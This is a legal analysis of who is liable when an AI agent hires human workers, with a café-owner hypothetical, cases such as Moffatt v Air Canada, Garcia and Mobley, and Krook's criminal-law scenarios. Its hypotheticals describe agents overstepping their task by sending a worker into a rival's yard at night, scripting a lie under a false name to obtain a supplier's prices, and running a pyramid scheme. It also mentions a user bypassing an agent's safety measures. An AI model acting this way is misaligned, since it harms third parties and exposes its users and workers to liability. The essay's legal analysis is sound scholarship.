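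Even a poor review has some value for accountability, because the worker can ask a named person for reasons and a court can question that person. But if the reviewer can't say what they considered apart from the agent's recommendation, the law should treat the decision as automated and hold the employer to the stricter rules.

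## When are the agent's user and developer liable for the harm it causes through workers?

A dismissed worker can get an explanation or a review under the rules on automated decisions. Those rules don't provide compensation for worker A's injured ankle or for the supplier whose confidential price list worker B obtained under a false name, so A and the supplier would have to sue. An AI agent can't be sued, so the obvious defendants are the café owner who used it and the company that developed it. Most such claims fall under tort law, which sets out when someone must pay for harming another person, even if the two never had a contract.

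### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A café's buyer who orders coffee beans is an agent in this sense, and the café has to pay for the beans as if the owner had ordered them.

The order binds the café only if the buyer had authority to place it. Actual authority covers what the buyer reasonably believes the owner wants, judging by what the owner has said and done. Apparent authority covers what outsiders reasonably believe the buyer may do, judging by the owner's conduct. If the owner introduces the buyer to a supplier and later tells the buyer to stop ordering, but doesn't tell the supplier, the supplier can still enforce the next order.

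Software doesn't fit this scheme well. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's influential summary of US law, reserves agency for persons and treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program can't agree to the role or owe anyone loyalty. A supplier can often sue a human buyer who exceeds their authority, but nobody can sue a program. Actual authority is especially hard to apply because it depends on the agent's reasonable beliefs, and courts have no settled way to establish what a language model believed.

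In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) also starts from the position that current law treats AI systems as tools. Some scholars would instead make the system a legal person that owes damages itself. Herbosch objects that lawmakers would then have to define what the system can legally do, give it property and appoint a human to represent it. This would take a lot of work and still leave a human in charge.

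### Contracts and statements

Treating the AI agent as a tool makes contracts fairly simple. Every American state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. It lets "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without anyone reviewing each step, form contracts even if no human knew about the deal. The federal E-SIGN Act requires the program's action to be legally attributable to the person it binds. The café owner chose the agent and gave it a card, so its actions should be easy to attribute to the owner, who therefore owes A and B their pay.

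The same approach applies to statements. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page where the airline said it didn't accept applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund, and Moffatt took the dispute to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia.

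In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. That claim requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and saw no reason why customers should check one part of the site against another.

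The case is famous mainly for the idea that a chatbot might be a separate legal entity. News reports attributed that phrase to the airline, but it was how Rivers characterised the airline's argument. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a lawyer's commentary, Sookman (2024) considers the decision an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. That criticism is fair, although the airline gave the tribunal little to analyse. It didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so Rivers never had to consider how much testing an unpredictable system needs.

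The decision would help A if the café owner's agent had promised that the yard was safe or that A had permission to enter. It helps the supplier much less, because the false statement came from B, a human, and the supplier did not know that the café owner had anything to do with the call.

### Negligence when the agent picks the task

A's claim against the owner would be for negligence. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by being less careful than a reasonable person, and caused a kind of harm that the law compensates.

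People generally have to take reasonable care when their conduct creates a risk of physical injury, including when they use an AI agent. They have no general duty to protect strangers from losing money. Herbosch explains that a user's duty otherwise depends on their relationship with the victim, such as a doctor's with a patient or an airline's with a customer. The café owner has no such relationship with the rival's supplier.

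A court would then look at the owner's conduct. Was it reasonable to choose this agent, give it a card and a login, and let it hire people without asking? American courts sometimes answer such questions with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose that one in 1,000 night-time errands on someone else's property ends in a $20,000 injury. The expected loss is $20 per errand, and the owner could have avoided it by spending a minute reading the task and cancelling it. On these invented figures, the owner should have read it. The same minute would be harder to justify for a $1 task such as following a social media account, where nobody is likely to get hurt.

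Herbosch uses the formula in a similar way. Users must pick a system suited to the job and supervise it as far as practical. If they can't supervise it, they may still be negligent for using it at all, or for continuing after they had reason to stop. The café owner's position would therefore get worse over time. An owner who notices a $25 payment to a stranger on Monday and doesn't ask what it was for has a poor excuse if the agent pays someone to do something harmful on Thursday.

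Causation is often the hardest part of a claim about AI. The claimant must show that the harm would probably not have happened if the defendant had been careful, but even a well-made system makes mistakes, and so do the people who check it. A patient with a wrong diagnosis may be unable to show that a careful doctor would have caught the error. Causation is easier for A to show because the agent's instructions were in plain language, and anyone who read them would have noticed that they sent a stranger into a rival's yard at night.

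The defendant must also have been able to foresee the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), its analysis of a bill on AI defences, that courts may struggle with this requirement because autonomous systems can surprise their developers and users. Herbosch thinks this worry rests on a misunderstanding, because the law requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable. The café owner need only have been able to foresee that a person sent to an unfamiliar place in the dark might fall, not that a step would be broken.

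But the owner may not have been able to foresee that the agent would send anyone anywhere. Herbosch assumes that AI systems have specific tasks and that their typical failures are easy to name, such as an incorrect analysis or a car crash, and accepts that the argument may weaken as AI becomes more autonomous. An agent with a browser, a payment card and access to thousands of workers already doesn't fit that assumption. It can cause almost any harm that someone will cause for $40, and "harm of some kind" is too broad a category to be useful in deciding what the owner could foresee.

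A court could instead ask which powers the user knowingly gave the agent. A user who connected it to a hiring marketplace should expect some errands to go wrong. A user who asked a general-purpose assistant to research a competitor, without knowing it could hire people, has a much better defence. That defence will weaken as more people learn what agents can do.

### When the worker is a contractor

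If B were the café owner's employee, the owner would normally be vicariously liable for wrongs B committed in the course of the job, even if the owner wasn't careless. The owner generally isn't liable for the wrongs of an independent contractor. In *Barclays Bank v Various Claimants* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that the bank wasn't vicariously liable for alleged sexual assaults by a self-employed doctor who had examined its job applicants.

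The usual justification is that contractors decide how to do the work, so they are in the best position to prevent accidents, buy insurance and charge for both. That is true of a plumber, but not of someone who accepts a fixed $40 to follow an agent's script and probably has no liability insurance. Such a worker may still count as a contractor for vicarious liability, even in California. The state's strict ABC test covers wages and other employment rights, but courts generally decide vicarious liability under an older test that focuses on control.

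There are exceptions to the contractor rule, and three of them could matter when an agent does the hiring:

- **Negligent selection.** A hirer must take reasonable care to choose a competent contractor. An agent that picks the cheapest applicant to drive a van, without checking for a driving licence, could make its user liable for the crash.
- **Dangerous work.** A hirer can't pass on all responsibility for work with a special, recognisable danger, such as demolition. Photographing a yard or making a phone call wouldn't qualify.
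- **Harmful instructions.** Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who negligently gives a contractor an order is liable for any physical harm the contractor causes by following it.

The exception for instructions is the most important one for AI agents. An agent may specify the place, the time, the camera angle and the words to use on the phone, whereas a customer who hires a plumber rarely explains how to do the repair. The more the agent specifies, the more likely any harm is to come from its instructions.

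It's less clear that the café owner "gave" the instruction. If the agent is a tool, a court could attribute its messages to the owner, as with a contract. The court would still have to find the owner negligent. Because a machine's output can't be negligent by itself, the negligence would have to lie in letting the agent send instructions that nobody had read. The exception also doesn't help the supplier, because it covers only physical harm and the supplier lost only money. It could help a passer-by whom a worker injured while following the agent's instructions, but the passer-by would have to prove that the owner should have supervised the agent better.

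### Does ordinary law cope?

Herbosch concludes that existing law needs "targeted refinements" to deal with AI agents, and opposes an entirely new system. The opposing view is that AI is too unpredictable and opaque for existing legal categories to work. Herbosch cites proposals to make AI systems legal persons and to extend to them the strict liability rules for abnormally dangerous activities. He regards much of this as technological exceptionalism, the belief that a sufficiently new technology requires new law.

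The main evidence for Herbosch's view is that courts have solved similar problems before. Medical outcomes are also uncertain, and a patient often can't prove that better treatment would have led to recovery. Some courts therefore compensate patients for a lost chance. If careless treatment reduced a patient's chance of recovery from 40% to 20%, the patient can receive part of the damages even though recovery was never likely. Herbosch would extend such rules to victims of AI. Lawmakers could also make the defendant disprove causation, which would give users and developers a reason to keep good logs.

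Herbosch is less conservative than this summary may suggest. The article's economic analysis favours strict liability for developers, meaning liability without proof of carelessness, except where a well-informed user freely took the risk or society at large gets much of the benefit. Herbosch then finds that neither negligence nor product liability achieves this. So the disagreement with the reformers is mostly about method. Herbosch thinks courts can get much of the way by reinterpreting existing rules, for example by treating bad training data as a manufacturing defect. (Proposals for strict liability and compulsory insurance are a separate subject.)

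The argument is persuasive for the cases Herbosch considers, which involve a doctor using AI to read scans, the driver of a semi-autonomous car, and a client who replaces a lawyer with software. The AI doesn't pay another person to act in any of these cases. When it does, the worker's own decision can break the chain of causation, because courts are reluctant to blame an earlier party for what someone else freely chose to do. Herbosch doubts that this will matter much for AI, since a person can be negligent by enabling someone else's negligence. That seems right about A, who merely stumbled. B deliberately lied, which is a stronger reason not to hold earlier parties liable, though a weaker one if the lie was in the instructions.

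### Is the agent a product?

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer they had no contract with. It applies only to products, which courts have traditionally understood as tangible things. An AI agent usually runs on its developer's servers and users pay a monthly fee for it, so the developer can argue that it sells a service.

The leading US ruling concerns a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had allegedly become obsessed with characters on the Character.AI app, died by suicide. Character Technologies argued that software isn't a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. On May 21, 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, refused to dismiss the product liability claim. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* explains that she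 treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that most of the other tort claims also survived.

Lawyers disagree about how much this ruling decided. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) places it in a line of cases, beginning with social media, in which courts look at a product's function and design. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes the product question as still open. Mondaq's reading is safer, because the judge decided only whether the case could continue, and the parties settled before anyone had to prove a defect.

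In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated 12 cases about psychological harm from ChatGPT (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the family of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argues that the chatbot was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death, and said in its filing that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). In three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI also argues that ChatGPT can't be a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

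An agent that hires people should be easier to classify as a product than a chatbot. The developer could argue that the instruction to use a false name is expression because it consists of words, but the agent also chose a worker and released money. A claimant can leave the words aside and object to the product's design, which let software hire a stranger without anyone's approval.

Garcia also sued Google, partly as the maker of a component, arguing that its technology went into the app. The judge let that claim proceed. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* treats this as one of the ruling's three main issues. A company that supplies only the language model might therefore have to defend itself alongside the company that built the agent around it.

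### Defects and warnings

A product can be defective without being broken. Some American courts ask whether it was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect. Others ask whether the manufacturer could have reduced a foreseeable risk with a reasonable alternative design, and whether not using that design made the product "not reasonably safe". Garcia (2025) made the second kind of argument to the US Senate, testifying that the companies could have designed their products differently.

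Claimants often struggle to identify a better design for a language model, because training that prevents one error might cause another. For an agent that hires people, they can propose a simple change, which is to require the user's approval before each hire. OpenTrain already makes the user confirm every hire before a contract exists, so this step is clearly possible and inexpensive. The developer can reply that customers buy agents to avoid such interruptions. That is a reasonable objection to approving every email, but a weaker one to approving a stranger's entry into someone's yard.

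A developer can also be liable for failing to warn about a foreseeable risk. Herbosch notes that the warning normally has to reach the person who uses or oversees the product, not necessarily the person it injures. If the developer had told the café owner that the agent might hire people and give them false pretexts, the developer's defence would be stronger and the owner's weaker, since the owner would have gone ahead knowing the risk. But neither of them would have warned A. A better warning would appear in the job listing, and the developer could design the agent to put it there.

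### The new European rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, treats software as a product, including cloud software but not free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. It covers products that companies place on the market from December 9, 2026. Older agents stay under the old rules unless the developer substantially modifies them. Developers replace the models inside their agents so often that many agents will probably come under the new rules soon.

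Under the directive, a claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the developer refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. Makers of defective components can be liable too. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the claimant may be able to sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative.

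However, only individuals can claim under the directive, not companies. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss.

It also doesn't apply to someone who only uses a product, such as the café owner. In 2022, the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. Under certain conditions, courts would have presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output, and could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who sues a user in Europe therefore has to prove fault and causation under ordinary national law. This matters for agents that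 hire people because the user's decisions about money, access and supervision can be as important as the developer's design.

### When the developer is the employer's agent

A developer may also be liable because it does part of an employer's job. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and every company rejected him. He sued Workday for discrimination based on race, age and disability. US discrimination statutes apply to employers, but Workday would not have been his employer.

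In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco let the case continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. The statutes define an employer to include its agents, and according to the complaint, companies had delegated to Workday the traditional task of rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Lin distinguished this from selling a spreadsheet program, which an employer might use to sort applicants but has no part in the decision. In May 2025, she allowed the age claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated.

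The agent here is Workday, a company and therefore a legal person, so the problem with treating software as an agent doesn't arise. A business that sells an AI recruiter could be in the same position. The theory is weaker against a company that supplies only a general-purpose model. For example, Andon Labs decided to put a model in charge of hiring at Andon Market, and the model's developer could argue that no employer had delegated anything to the developer.

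*Mobley* gives little protection to most workers on RentAHuman, because the statutes mainly cover employees and applicants for employment, and someone applying to do a single errand is usually neither. The case also doesn't directly apply to A's ankle or the price list, because it relies on a definition in discrimination law that isn't part of ordinary tort law.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

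Since January 1, 2026, defendants in California can't escape liability by arguing that an AI acted autonomously. This rule, Civil Code section 1714.46 (passed as AB 316), covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, so it would apply to both the café owner and the developer.

California's law against blaming the software for harm may have been unnecessary. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no defendant who had won with this defence, and gave Air Canada as its example of one who had tried it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. Still, it prevents companies from litigating the argument for years and makes clear to users that they can't rely on it.

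Claimants still have to prove every element of their case. During the debate, the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce worried that the bill might exclude any evidence of how an AI had behaved. The final text expressly allows defendants to present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of "any other person or entity". A jury could presumably assign part of the blame to A or to the developer, but none to the AI.

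The forbidden defence and the permitted evidence differ only slightly. The café owner can't argue, "The agent did this by itself, so I'm not liable," but can argue that no reasonable person would have expected an agent to hire someone for a market research task. Both arguments rely on the same surprising behaviour, but a court can test the second against facts such as the product's warnings, settings and past behaviour.

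### A's claim for the injury

A has a reasonable case against the café owner, unless A is legally an employee and has to use workers' compensation instead. The injury is physical, the instruction led directly to it, and a quick check would have prevented it. The dispute would mostly be about whether the owner knew the agent could hire people. The agent's settings and log would be the best evidence, and the owner or the developer probably has both.

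A's claim is weaker because A walked into a dark yard without permission. Most American states reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault. If A's losses were $10,000 and a jury put 40% of the blame on A, A could recover at most $6,000. In a few states, including Virginia and Maryland, A would normally get nothing.

Contractors face a further obstacle in California. Under a doctrine that began with *Privette v. Superior Court* (1993), courts presume that a person who hires a contractor hands over responsibility for workplace safety to the contractor. The hirer remains liable if they kept control over the work and used it in a way that contributed to the injury. A would therefore want to show that the agent had specified the yard, the hour and perhaps the route, rather than just asking for photographs of the rival's business.

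Suing the developer would be harder in the United States. A would have to persuade a court that the agent is a product and that its design was defective, probably because it lacked an approval step. A would also have to show that an approval step would have prevented the harm. If the owner habitually approved the agent's requests without reading them, the developer could argue that the owner would have approved this one too.

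The EU directive would make A's claim against the developer considerably easier, provided that the new rules cover the agent. As a person with a physical injury, A could claim under the directive, and the court could order the developer to hand over its records. The developer couldn't reduce its liability to A by pointing to the café owner's carelessness, though A's own carelessness could still reduce it. The main uncertainty is how much safety people are entitled to expect from software that sends strangers on errands, which no court has yet had to decide.

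### The supplier's claim over the price list

The supplier's easiest target is B. Someone who knowingly makes a false statement, intending another person to rely on it, is liable for the resulting loss, and B knew that the name was false. B had earned $40, so winning such a case might not be worth the legal fees. (Whether B also committed a crime is a separate question.)

The café owner is harder to hold liable because the supplier lost only money, and negligence law provides little remedy for purely financial loss. The owner also isn't vicariously liable for a contractor. Nor did the owner personally commit fraud, which requires knowing that a statement is false or not caring whether it is true. The agent wrote the lie, but it is a tool and has no knowledge that the law could attribute to the owner.

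Courts have sometimes looked for that knowledge in the people behind the software. *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a Singapore case, concerned a trading program that had made deals at about 250 times the market rate. The court asked what the programmer had known and intended, which made sense because the program followed fixed rules that the programmer had written. Nobody at the café or the developer wrote a rule about phoning suppliers under a false name, so there may be no person who had that knowledge.

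The supplier could also argue that B was the café owner's agent in the legal sense. B is a person and can fill that role, and a principal is liable for an agent's lie if the principal authorised it. But the owner never knowingly authorised a lie, and it is unsettled whether an instruction from the owner's software would count as authorisation. Apparent authority doesn't help, because the supplier never believed it was speaking to the café's representative.

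Trade secret law offers a better claim. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person can be liable for acquiring or using a trade secret if they knew or had reason to know that someone obtained it by improper means, such as misrepresentation. The owner may have known nothing during the call, but will probably learn where the prices came from if the agent reports back. An owner who then uses them to negotiate a better deal could owe damages, and a court could order the owner to stop. An owner who doesn't ask how the agent got a rival's confidential prices could also be liable, because "reason to know" covers facts that should have made the owner suspicious. The supplier would have to show that the list was valuable because it was secret and that it had taken reasonable steps to protect it. Having read the prices out to an unknown caller would weaken its case on the second point.

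The developer is unlikely to owe the supplier anything. Product liability doesn't cover purely financial loss in the United States or the EU, and the EU directive also excludes companies as claimants. AB 316 wouldn't change this, because it removes a defence without creating a new claim. An agent that causes a $10,000 injury could therefore cost its developer more than one that pays people to lie to a hundred suppliers to get their price lists, so developers have less financial reason to prevent the lying.

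## Who is guilty when workers unknowingly carry out parts of a crime?

The supplier could go to the police about the price list as well as suing. A civil court can order someone to pay because they were careless, but carelessness is rarely enough for a criminal conviction. Most crimes require both a prohibited act and a guilty mind (*mens rea*), which means intent, knowledge or recklessness, depending on the crime. A customer who leaves a café with someone else's umbrella isn't a thief if they thought it was their own. A few crimes, such as speeding, require no guilty mind (strict liability).

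Usually the person who carries out a criminal act also has the guilty mind, but splitting a plan into errands can leave the act and the guilty mind with different people. In Krook's hypothetical, a user gets an agent to plan a terrorist attack, and the agent hires strangers for five errands. Each errand is legal and none reveals the plan, so the workers unknowingly prepare the attack and only the user has a guilty mind.

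Courts have long known how to convict a user who deliberately gets unknowing workers to carry out a crime. They would have more difficulty if the user meant no harm and the AI agent came up with the crime, because an agent isn't a person and can't have a guilty mind in law. The Law Commission's discussion paper considers this difficulty for crimes that require knowledge or intent when AI acts autonomously, according to PPC Land's *Law Commission publishes discussion paper on AI legal challenges*.

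### Innocent agents

In criminal law, an innocent agent is a person whom someone else uses to commit a crime without that person's knowledge. "Agent" here does not refer to AI. In *Saunders and Archer* (1573), a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she passed it to their child, who ate it and died. The husband was guilty of murder. A court treats the innocent person much like a tool, and the person who used them as the perpetrator.

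Krook also relies on *Cogan and Leak*, an English case from 1975. Leak persuaded a drunken friend, Cogan, to have sex with Leak's wife, who did not consent. Cogan said he believed that she did. Krook wrongly states that nobody charged Cogan. Quimbee's *Regina v. Cogan and Leak* explains that a jury convicted him of rape because his belief was unreasonable. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because a man who really believed that the woman consented was not guilty of rape, even if his belief was unreasonable, as the case summary *Regina v Cogan and Another* records. The judges upheld Leak's conviction for aiding and abetting, since he had used Cogan "as a means to procure a criminal purpose".

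Ignorance does not always keep a person out of court. Cogan went through a trial and an appeal before his mistake helped him, and it might not help him today, because English law now requires a belief in consent to be reasonable. For many other crimes an honest mistake is still enough to avoid conviction, although a jury is less likely to believe a defendant who claims an unreasonable one.

US federal law reaches a similar result by statute. Someone who wilfully causes another person to do what would be a crime is punishable as if they had done it themselves.

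Both systems require a guilty person behind the innocent one. If the café owner had told the agent to trick the supplier, and B had sincerely thought the supplier had agreed to the call, the owner would be in Leak's position despite the software in between. But the owner asked only why a rival was doing well. The AI agent can't take Leak's place, and a court can't combine B's act with a plan that no human made.

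### Two cases without AI

Humans have used unwitting workers in serious crimes. Two recent cases, neither involving an AI agent, show what can happen to those workers.

On February 13, 2017, at Kuala Lumpur airport, two women smeared a nerve agent on the face of Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader. He died within two hours. Siti Aisyah, from Indonesia, and Doan Thi Huong, from Vietnam, said they thought it was a prank for a hidden-camera show. They knew their alleged recruiters, four North Korean men, only by code names. All four men left Malaysia that morning.

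Ng (2018) reported in *Judge Finds Conspiracy to Kill Kim With VX, Women to Testify* that the trial judge was not persuaded by the prank explanation. He inferred an intention to kill from how the women carried out the attack and from their hurry to wash their hands afterwards. He ordered them to present a defence, and they faced the death penalty if convicted.

In March 2019 the prosecution dropped the murder charge against Aisyah without giving a reason, according to DW's *Indonesian freed in Kim Jong Nam murder trial*. Indonesia had applied diplomatic pressure. The court discharged Aisyah without acquitting her. BenarNews' *Murder Charge Dropped for Second Defendant in Killing of Kim Jong Nam* (2019) reports that Huong then pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of causing injury by dangerous means. The judge sentenced her to three years and four months, counted from her arrest. DW's *Kim Jong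 Nam killing suspect freed* (2019) reports that she left prison that May.

No court decided whether the women knew what they were doing, so the case doesn't establish that the law protects innocent agents. Judges and juries have to infer what a defendant knew from conduct, as this case illustrates, and a worker who follows strange instructions exactly may look like a conspirator. The messages containing those instructions could be the worker's best evidence. Aisyah and Huong spent about two years in custody, while the men who allegedly instructed them were never tried.

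Loletha Hall, an Uber driver in Ohio, was almost certainly innocent. On March 25, 2024, scammers phoned an elderly farmer, William Brock, several times and threatened to kill him and his family unless he paid $12,000. They also sent Hall to his house to collect a package. Brock believed she had come on behalf of the people trying to steal from him and shot her six times. There is no evidence that Hall knew about the scam, according to Court TV's *Man sentenced for killing Uber driver sent to his home by scammers* (2026).

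Brock claimed self-defence, but a jury convicted him of murder in January 2026. According to Dayton Daily News' *83-year-old man gets 21 years to life for murder of Uber driver* (2026), he planned to appeal, and the FBI was still investigating the scammers when the judge sentenced him in February.

If Hall had collected the money, the scammers would have been guilty of taking it through her, and she would have committed no crime. That rule could not have protected her from Brock, because the victim of a plan like this meets only the worker and may mistake the worker for the criminal. Worker A faces some of the same danger when photographing a rival's yard at night.

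### Workers who know part of the plan

Many workers will know more than Hall did, but not everything. Someone who helps or encourages another person's crime is an accessory, or accomplice, and is guilty of the same offence as the person who carries it out. For example, a getaway driver who waits outside a bank during a robbery is guilty of robbery.

The leading English decision on accessories is the UK Supreme Court's *R v Jogee* (2016). An accessory must have helped or encouraged the crime, and must have intended to do so while knowing the facts that made it a crime, but doesn't have to want the crime to happen. Someone who supplies a gun to help a customer commit a robbery can be guilty even if they don't care whether the robbery takes place. So a worker who knows what a task is for has no defence in saying that they only wanted the $40.

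Two earlier cases that the judges discussed show how much an accessory has to know to be guilty. In *Johnson v Youden* (1950), a builder sold a house for £250 more than the legal maximum. Two of the solicitors who handled the sale did not know that the buyer had already paid the extra £250, and a court quashed their convictions for helping. In *Maxwell* (1978), a man guided a car to a country inn, knowing that the men in the car planned a violent attack there. He did not know what form the attack would take, but he was guilty because he knew it would be one of a range of possible attacks and helped anyway.

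An errand worker who has no idea that a crime is planned is in the same position as the solicitors. A worker who realises that the customer is planning either a burglary or an assault is closer to Maxwell, even if they never find out which.

An AI agent could also talk a worker into a crime. Krook discusses Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a Replika chatbot that he intended to kill Queen Elizabeth II. The chatbot called this "very wise". Police later arrested him with a crossbow in the grounds of Windsor Castle (Krook mistakenly says Buckingham Palace). A human who said the same thing might have been guilty as an accessory, because even a few words of encouragement can be enough. The chatbot could not be an accessory, but Chail still received a nine-year sentence. A worker who knowingly commits a crime at an agent's suggestion is likewise guilty, even if no one can be prosecuted for suggesting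 it.

### Two corrections to Krook's law

In 2016, the UK Supreme Court also corrected a rule on which Krook still relies. Under *Chan Wing-Siu* (1985), when two people set out to commit one crime and one of them went on to commit another, their partner was guilty of both if they had foreseen the other crime as a possibility. The court held that a jury may treat foresight as evidence that someone intended to help, but that foresight can't replace that intention.

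Krook applies the old rule to a user who asks an agent for one crime and gets a worse one, saying that the user's guilt depends on whether they foresaw the worse crime as a possible outcome. A jury would now have to be sure that the user intended the worse crime, at least in the sense of accepting it as part of the plan if the need arose. The UK Supreme Court gives the example of someone who encourages a friend to take a bicycle without permission and return it later. If the friend keeps the bicycle, only the friend is guilty of theft. Similarly, a user who asks for one misleading phone call hasn't necessarily agreed to a burglary, even if they knew their agent was unpredictable.

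The other correction is that some workers are less safe from prosecution than Krook suggests. He says that if the user gives up on a planned bank robbery, people who had helped to prepare it are immune from prosecution unless they encouraged the user. He cites a 2006 Law Commission report, but Parliament changed the law the following year. Under the Serious Crime Act 2007, a person commits an offence by doing something capable of assisting a crime if they intend to assist it, or believe that the crime will happen and that their act will help. The crime doesn't have to take place. Someone who acted reasonably in the circumstances as they believed them to be has a defence.

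The law therefore gives users more protection than Krook does from liability for crimes they merely foresaw, and gives less to workers who knowingly help. These differences don't affect workers who had no idea they were helping with a crime.

### Wilful blindness

A rule that protects people who don't know the facts gives them a reason not to find out. Courts respond with the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats someone who deliberately avoids the truth as if they knew it. Krook mentions it only briefly, saying that a worker with a "don't ask questions" approach might have a guilty mind.

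In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man accepted $100 from a stranger in Mexico to drive a car across the border. He noticed a hidden compartment but did not look inside. It held 110 pounds of marijuana, and an appeal court upheld his conviction for knowingly bringing in the drug. In a patent case, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court summarized the criminal rule as requiring that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. English courts similarly treat a person who shuts their eyes to the obvious as having knowledge.

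A worker who should have been suspicious but was too trusting doesn't meet this test, because it requires knowledge and the worker was only careless.

The test will often be hard to apply to errands for AI agents, because workers on these marketplaces rarely learn the aim behind a task. Mehta and Deshkumar note that this creates plausible deniability. A worker should still ask the agent what the job is for, even though it may give a false answer. Someone who had suspicions, asked, and believed a plausible explanation has a much better defence than someone who had the same suspicions and avoided the question. The site's record of the conversation would help to show which happened.

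### "Make me lots of money"

Krook applies these rules to five scenarios. In the first, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, in which members earn money mainly by recruiting new members who pay to join. It hires people through the marketplace Fiverr to establish a company and organise meetings. Within weeks, the scheme has weekly meetings and a fringe religion to inspire its followers. The user, who never wanted a crime, is shocked on returning.

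| Party | Act | Guilty mind | Guilty, according to Krook |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Gave the agent a goal | None | No |
| AI agent | Committed or coordinated the crime | Not applicable | No |
| Developer | Built the agent | None | No |
| Workers | Helped to carry out the crime | Depends on what they knew | Depends on what they knew |

Krook concludes that a crime has occurred and that perhaps nobody is responsible for it. *Secondary Liability*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for English prosecutors, states that each offence has at least one principal, someone who commits it directly. If the workers are innocent and the agent can't be a principal, it's hard to see who the principal could be.

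But the example is less favourable to the user than the table suggests. Since 2008, UK consumer law has made it an offence for a trader to run a pyramid scheme, and prosecutors do not have to prove intent. If a court treated the agent as the user's tool, a user in business could be guilty even though the scheme surprised them. A trader who took all reasonable precautions has a defence, but this user would have to explain why they left the agent unsupervised for weeks. The argument for a gap is stronger for crimes such as fraud, which require a guilty mind.

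The table also records only the moment when the user finds out. The user acts knowingly from then on, so one who keeps the money and lets the meetings continue is in a very different position from one who shuts the scheme down and returns the money. The workers may not stay ignorant either. Someone who registers a company might never learn what it does, but a worker who runs its meetings every week would soon hear members being told to recruit others.

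In the second scenario, the user deliberately bypasses the agent's safety measures to have a crime committed, and is clearly guilty. In the third, nobody can identify the user. In the fourth, several users each know part of the plan. In the fifth, AI agents instruct one another in a chain. Krook compares the agents and workers in this chain to terrorist cells, since one branch may not know what another is doing.

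Krook considers four parties in each of five scenarios, which gives 20 outcomes. In one the party is clearly guilty, in ten the party might be, depending on their knowledge, intent or negligence, and in nine the party is not. He concludes that there is a clear need for reform. But five of the nine are the AI agent itself, once in each scenario, and nobody expects every participant in a crime to be guilty. How often no one is guilty at all matters more. In the second scenario the user is guilty whatever the workers knew, and in the other four, whether anyone is guilty depends at least partly on the workers' knowledge.

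A user who intended a crime is guilty even if the police can't find them, so changing the definition of guilt wouldn't solve the problem of unknown users. Krook warns that the worker may then be the only person the police can identify, which gives the police a strong incentive to hold the worker responsible.

### Should workers be guilty without knowing?

Despite that danger, Krook proposes strict liability for both users and workers for "common knowledge risks". Once people generally know that agents commission a certain kind of crime, a worker who took part in one could be guilty without intending the crime or knowing about it.

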